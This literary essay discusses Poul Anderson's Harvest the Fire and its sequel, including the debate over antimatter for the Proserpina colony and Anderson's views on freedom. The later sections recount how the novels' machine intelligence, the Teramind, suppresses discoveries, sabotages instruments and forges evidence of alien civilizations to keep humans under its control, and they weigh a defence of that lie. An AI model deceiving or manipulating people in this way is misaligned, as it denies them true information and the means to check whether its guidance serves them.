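Lirion asks for the antimatter before he turns to theft. His argument with Venator about it (pp. 68–72) is the novel's central debate, and Shackley quotes much of it in *Production Of Anti-Matter* (2026). Venator asks why the Federation owes the Lunarians anything. He says they went to live on the edge of deep space because they wanted no part of its civilization, and asks whether they have now concluded "that altruism is, after all, a virtue". He adds that they loathe the Federation, have "nothing to exchange that we need", and are "not dying of hunger or cold".

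Lirion answers that without more energy his people will be imprisoned in sameness. He also argues that the Federation would gain from helping them, because a new and strange society would shake it out of its stagnation. Venator thinks, but does not say, "that is exactly what we fear".

Lirion and Venator therefore agree that a thriving Proserpina would unsettle the inner Solar System. Lirion offers this as a benefit in return, but it is Venator's real objection. Lirion has no chance to argue the point because Venator hides that objection behind three others.

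Shackley gives fair answers to the three objections Venator states. The Lunarians' wish to live differently is no reason to refuse them, their request was an opportunity for reconciliation, and the Federation can spare what they ask for whether or not they loathe it. Venator's second objection, that Lirion has nothing to trade, is also odd coming from someone who speaks for a society that pays every citizen an income and asks for nothing in return. Anderson wrote many stories about merchants, but here it is the machines' agent who insists on trade, while the rebel asks for a gift.

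### Danger and art

Lirion's complaint about sameness resembles Nicol's complaint about art, and both men look for a remedy in a place where life is hard. Anderson himself made a similar argument in *Science Fiction and Freedom* (1978), a speech to a science fiction convention in Phoenix. He warned that a literature which turns away from the outside world usually "degenerates into mechanical, sterile self-imitation". Nicol could have said the same about his contemporaries' imitation *Odysseys*.

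But Anderson blamed inattention to the real world and did not claim that writers need danger. He cited Clifford Simak, among others, as a healthy writer, one who drew his strength from the farmland of the American Midwest. Anderson was also excited by what science had recently revealed, from DNA to exploding galaxies: "How infinitely much to write about!" A poet on a peaceful Earth could follow Simak's example without joining a hijacking.

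The speech does suggest a better argument for Nicol, which is that art needs something unknown. Nicol includes scientists among the people who now produce only variations, and the machines believe they already have a theory of everything. Anyone who wants to discover something may have to go where the machines are not in charge. Such places are dangerous, but the danger is incidental. This argument is more attractive than the one about strife and terror, because nobody has to suffer for the sake of the poem.

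Venator suggests a different remedy for sameness when he asks Lirion whether the Lunarians have "no inner resources". Lirion scoffs that machine intelligence admires its own "abstractions, mental constructs", which he says are not for living creatures. On Poul Anderson Appreciation, Shackley calls this a false choice, since human minds are capable of pure mathematics as well as friendship, art and everything else. Anderson himself gave much the same advice as Venator in *Freedom in the Future*, a 1973 interview for the libertarian magazine Reason. Poole and Scott asked him whether the oceans, the Moon or Mars might serve as a new frontier, and he doubted it. Unless someone invented an interstellar drive, he said, people would have to start "finding the frontiers within ourselves", and he saw no reason why they couldn't.

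Some of Nicol's tastes come from his author. Anderson told Poole and Scott that Kipling was the writer he tried to match, and Kipling is the last of the four predecessors Nicol names at the end. Anderson also agreed that he mostly wrote about doers and achievers, because "their stories are apt to be more interesting, at least to me". That is a good reason to write adventure stories, but a poor one to conclude that a civilization has failed because it offers few adventures.

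### Abundance or control

If Earth has stagnated, the cause may be abundance, which has removed the need for effort, or it may be that the machines have closed off the things most worth attempting. If the machines' control is the cause, people could recover their energy by ending it and still keep their comfort. If abundance is the cause, they would have to give up some of that comfort.

When Anderson spoke about his own time, he blamed control rather than wealth or machines. In the Phoenix speech, he said that every difficulty in the material world could have a technological solution, and he expected freedom to bring "an explosive release of creativity". In the Reason interview, he said that industrialism "provides for more individual diversity than any other system". He also described his stories about a league of interstellar merchants, in which automation strengthens individualism because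 a few people with enough computers can run an operation that once took a huge corporate bureaucracy.

The novel supports him only in part. The machines' control explains why so few people explore, since the authorities concealed Proserpina for generations and now refuse it fuel. It explains Nicol's trouble with poetry less well. Nobody censors him, and the cybercosm built a simulated Borges when he wanted to talk to the writer. Control could still cause his trouble indirectly, if a society that has stopped exploring also runs out of things to write about.

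Shackley mainly objects to how Anderson frames the choice. In his Poul Anderson Appreciation post on the briefing about Lirion, he argues that Anderson encourages the common mistake of believing that peace means passivity. Readers then have to choose between passivity and violence, when "there are more than two options". Shackley wants an end to violence so that society can become more "interactive, dynamic and creative". He says that if the cybercosm wanted to serve people, it would find out what the malcontents want and help them do it, and they would lead humanity forward after argument and debate. Lirion's request is close to an invitation to try this.

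The cybercosm has a reason to decline, because its long-term plans depend on predicting what other minds will do, and a partner who is free to disagree is hard to predict. Given his interest in chaos theory, Anderson probably thought such foresight was impossible, and the story supports that view. If Venator had agreed to the request, the machines would have known how much antimatter the colony had and when it arrived. His refusal drives Lirion to a secret plot that the cybercosm fails to stop, and Venator is taken prisoner. Even a ruler who cared only about predictability should have considered cooperating.

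Anderson did imagine cooperation between people and artificial minds, but he placed it around other stars. In *The Fleet of Stars*, the colonists of the planet Amaterasu have developed what Kirkus Reviews (1997) calls "a planetary consciousness or Life Mother". Life Mothers guide the ecology of whole planets, and people flourish under their care. This partly answers Shackley and suggests that Anderson trusted artificial minds more readily when they had human origins, since downloaded personalities direct this work and sophotects were never human. Venator, a download who serves the cybercosm loyally, does not fit this pattern.

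### The few and the many

On page 147, during the voyage, Nicol admits that the existing order gives most people contentment, peace and prosperity, "but also adventure and achievement". Such things "may be old in history, but to each generation they are new", and his examples are a dawn, a boat, a mountain, an ancient monument and a young sweetheart. Shackley, on Poul Anderson Appreciation, takes him to mean Earth. The examples fit that reading, because people who live in caverns far beyond the planets have no dawns or boats, and their colony is too young for ancient monuments.

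This large concession damages Nicol's theory of art, because if a sweetheart can be new to each generation, so can a love poem. He also calls his yearnings "irrational, inchoate", which puts at least part of the fault in himself. Anderson was almost as frank when he told Locus that his preference for freedom was "partly an emotional matter". But Anderson also had intellectual reasons, and Nicol offers none on this page.

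Anderson's political arguments do not apply easily to the cybercosm. In the Phoenix speech, he recited a "devilish list" of tyranny, terrorism, war, famine, plague and ruined land, much of which also appears in Venator's mental list of abolished evils. He thought government had become a major part of the problem, and said its compulsion and regulation "might perhaps be bearable if it worked", but it did not. The cybercosm has ended the evils on both lists for most people, so Anderson's practical objection fails against it and only his objection in principle remains.

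Anderson was firmest about the right to leave. He told Poole and Scott that no government should ever stop anyone from leaving, perhaps not even a person under criminal indictment, though other people would not necessarily have to take the leavers in. When the interviewers asked whether people could also withdraw their property from a government's jurisdiction, he said probably not. These answers give the Lunarians a right to their colony and count against the officials who hid Proserpina, but they don't give Lirion a right to the Federation's antimatter.

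The theft does not overthrow anything either. Earth keeps its government, its incomes and nearly all of its stockpile. Shackley concludes that a few people want danger "and should be able to find it", and most of Earth could probably allow that without noticing a change. The cybercosm fears the example they would set, but people who merely live differently somewhere else do no wrong to those who watch them.

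But the fear of disorder has some basis. Publishers Weekly's review of the fourth volume, *The Fleet of Stars*, mentions nearly thirty years of increasingly violent fighting, which ends in the deaths of two of the book's most likable characters. Kinna, a young woman from Mars, dies in a gunfight there. Venator could cite these years as an example of the upheaval that Lirion had presented as a benefit. His difficulty is that people were fighting over rumors of a secret that the machines were keeping.

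Anderson also knew that people who leave can later lose their independence. He told Poole and Scott about the Norwegian noblemen who moved to Iceland in the ninth century to avoid living under a centralizing king. They set up assemblies to make law and judge disputes, but they had no executive, so whoever won a case had to collect the fine himself. Weak men put themselves under the protection of strong ones, the great families feuded, and by the thirteenth century they were slaughtering each other. One faction then sought help from the king of Norway, and Iceland lost its independence. Anderson called anarchism "a nice idea as long as only nice people are involved". Proserpina has a government, but it also has sword duels and settlers from an aristocratic tradition. If it followed the same course as Iceland, one of its factions would someday ask the cybercosm for help.

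It would be a mistake to read Nicol's choice as Anderson's recommendation. Anderson said in 1973 that he set up propositions in his stories that were "not necessarily ones I believe in", and gave as an example a story whose winning side favored feudalism. In *Thoughts On the Awards* (1983), a letter to the newsletter Prometheus, he called himself "a storyteller, not a preacher". He was puzzled that readers took "No Truce with Kings" for a libertarian tract, since the characters in it who attack planned societies want a feudal one. The Lunarians, with their lords and castles, are rebels of the same kind. Anderson obviously sympathized with them, but he did not offer their society as a model.

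### The invented civilization

In the Reason interview, Anderson suggested that freedom is "being in a cage which reaches further than you want to fly". He arrived at this definition by wondering how dedicated Communists could sincerely think of themselves as free. By his definition, most people under the cybercosm are free and Nicol is not. But the definition has a gap, because it counts a bird as free whether its keeper builds a larger cage or makes sure the bird doesn't want to fly so far.

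In *The Fleet of Stars* the machines try the second method. The Sun's gravity bends passing light to a focus far beyond the planets, so instruments stationed there can use the Sun as a telescope lens. News reaches Amaterasu that the Teramind has suppressed a discovery it made this way and sabotaged the Proserpinans' attempts to make their own gravitational lens. According to Hibbert's (1998) review for Prometheus, the cybercosm says it is not hiding the observations, only studying them so that it can present them calmly.

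A download of Anson Guthrie travels to the Solar System to investigate. Fenn, a young former policeman, raids a station on Mars that receives the data, and what he finds seems to reveal distant, ancient machine civilizations. Guthrie does not believe it and organizes a raid on the focus of the lens, where the true observations show that no such civilizations exist. According to Kirkus Reviews, the Teramind planned the deception to control the humans in its charge.

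Shackley writes on Poul Anderson Appreciation that the purpose is to keep people entranced by a fiction all their lives, so that they do not venture beyond the cybercosm's control. The method would probably work on someone like Nicol. He believes the great poems of the past left him nothing to write, and people who thought the galaxy was full of older and greater minds could similarly decide that humanity had nothing left to do.

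Chuan, the synnoiont on Mars, has to tell the lie to Fenn. He cannot look Fenn in the eye, so he stares out of the viewport at the night while he talks. A few pages later he praises the sophotects' pursuit of truth, saying that what was "only words and wistfulness" for the Buddha, Plato and Jesus "is real for the machine". He has also credited the social order with preventing famine, servitude and restrictions on speech. Shackley replies that people cannot speak freely while their thinking rests on a falsehood that someone else planted. He adds that the deception makes the cybercosm hard to believe in, because a pure intellect should be truthful. This second criticism is weaker, because a mind can care passionately about knowing the truth and still lie to others when the lie is useful.

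Someone with Venator's outlook could defend the plan by arguing that the lie itself injures nobody, and that a lifetime spent studying an imaginary civilization might be happy and even interesting, and would certainly be better than thirty years of fighting. But the plan ruins the strongest argument for the machines' order, which is that most people are content with it. Their contentment counts as approval only if they know what they are approving. Once the machines are willing to forge evidence about the universe, people have no good way to check whether the guidance serves them.

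It is unclear how far the forgery in the fourth volume reflects on the cybercosm of *Harvest the Fire*. That volume came out two years later, and Anderson had not planned the series as a whole, so he may not have had the forgery in mind when he wrote Venator's lines. The forgery also makes the machines' rule, which Publishers Weekly calls a "benign despotism", much easier to argue against than a despotism that kept everyone comfortable and always told the truth.

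In April 2026 two readers extended the argument in the comments on *Production Of Anti-Matter*. Sean Brooks wrote that the cybercosm wants a static society in which people are "nothing but Eloi, pampered pets of the AIs". The Eloi are the gentle, childlike people of H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, who lost their strength and intelligence over generations of living in safety. S. M. Stirling, whom Anderson had thanked in the acknowledgments of *The Stars Are Also Fire*, added "and eventually extinct."

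The shrinking population of the Solar System gives Stirling's remark some support, though a decline can level off and the machines show no wish to be rid of people. The more serious worry is that the machines don't need people. The Morlocks in Wells's novel keep the Eloi alive for food, but the sophotects' plans for the rest of time do not depend on there being any humans. People who stayed at home would therefore survive only as long as the machines remained kind. People in independent colonies would not have to rely on that kindness, which may be the most practical reason for giving Lirion his fuel.
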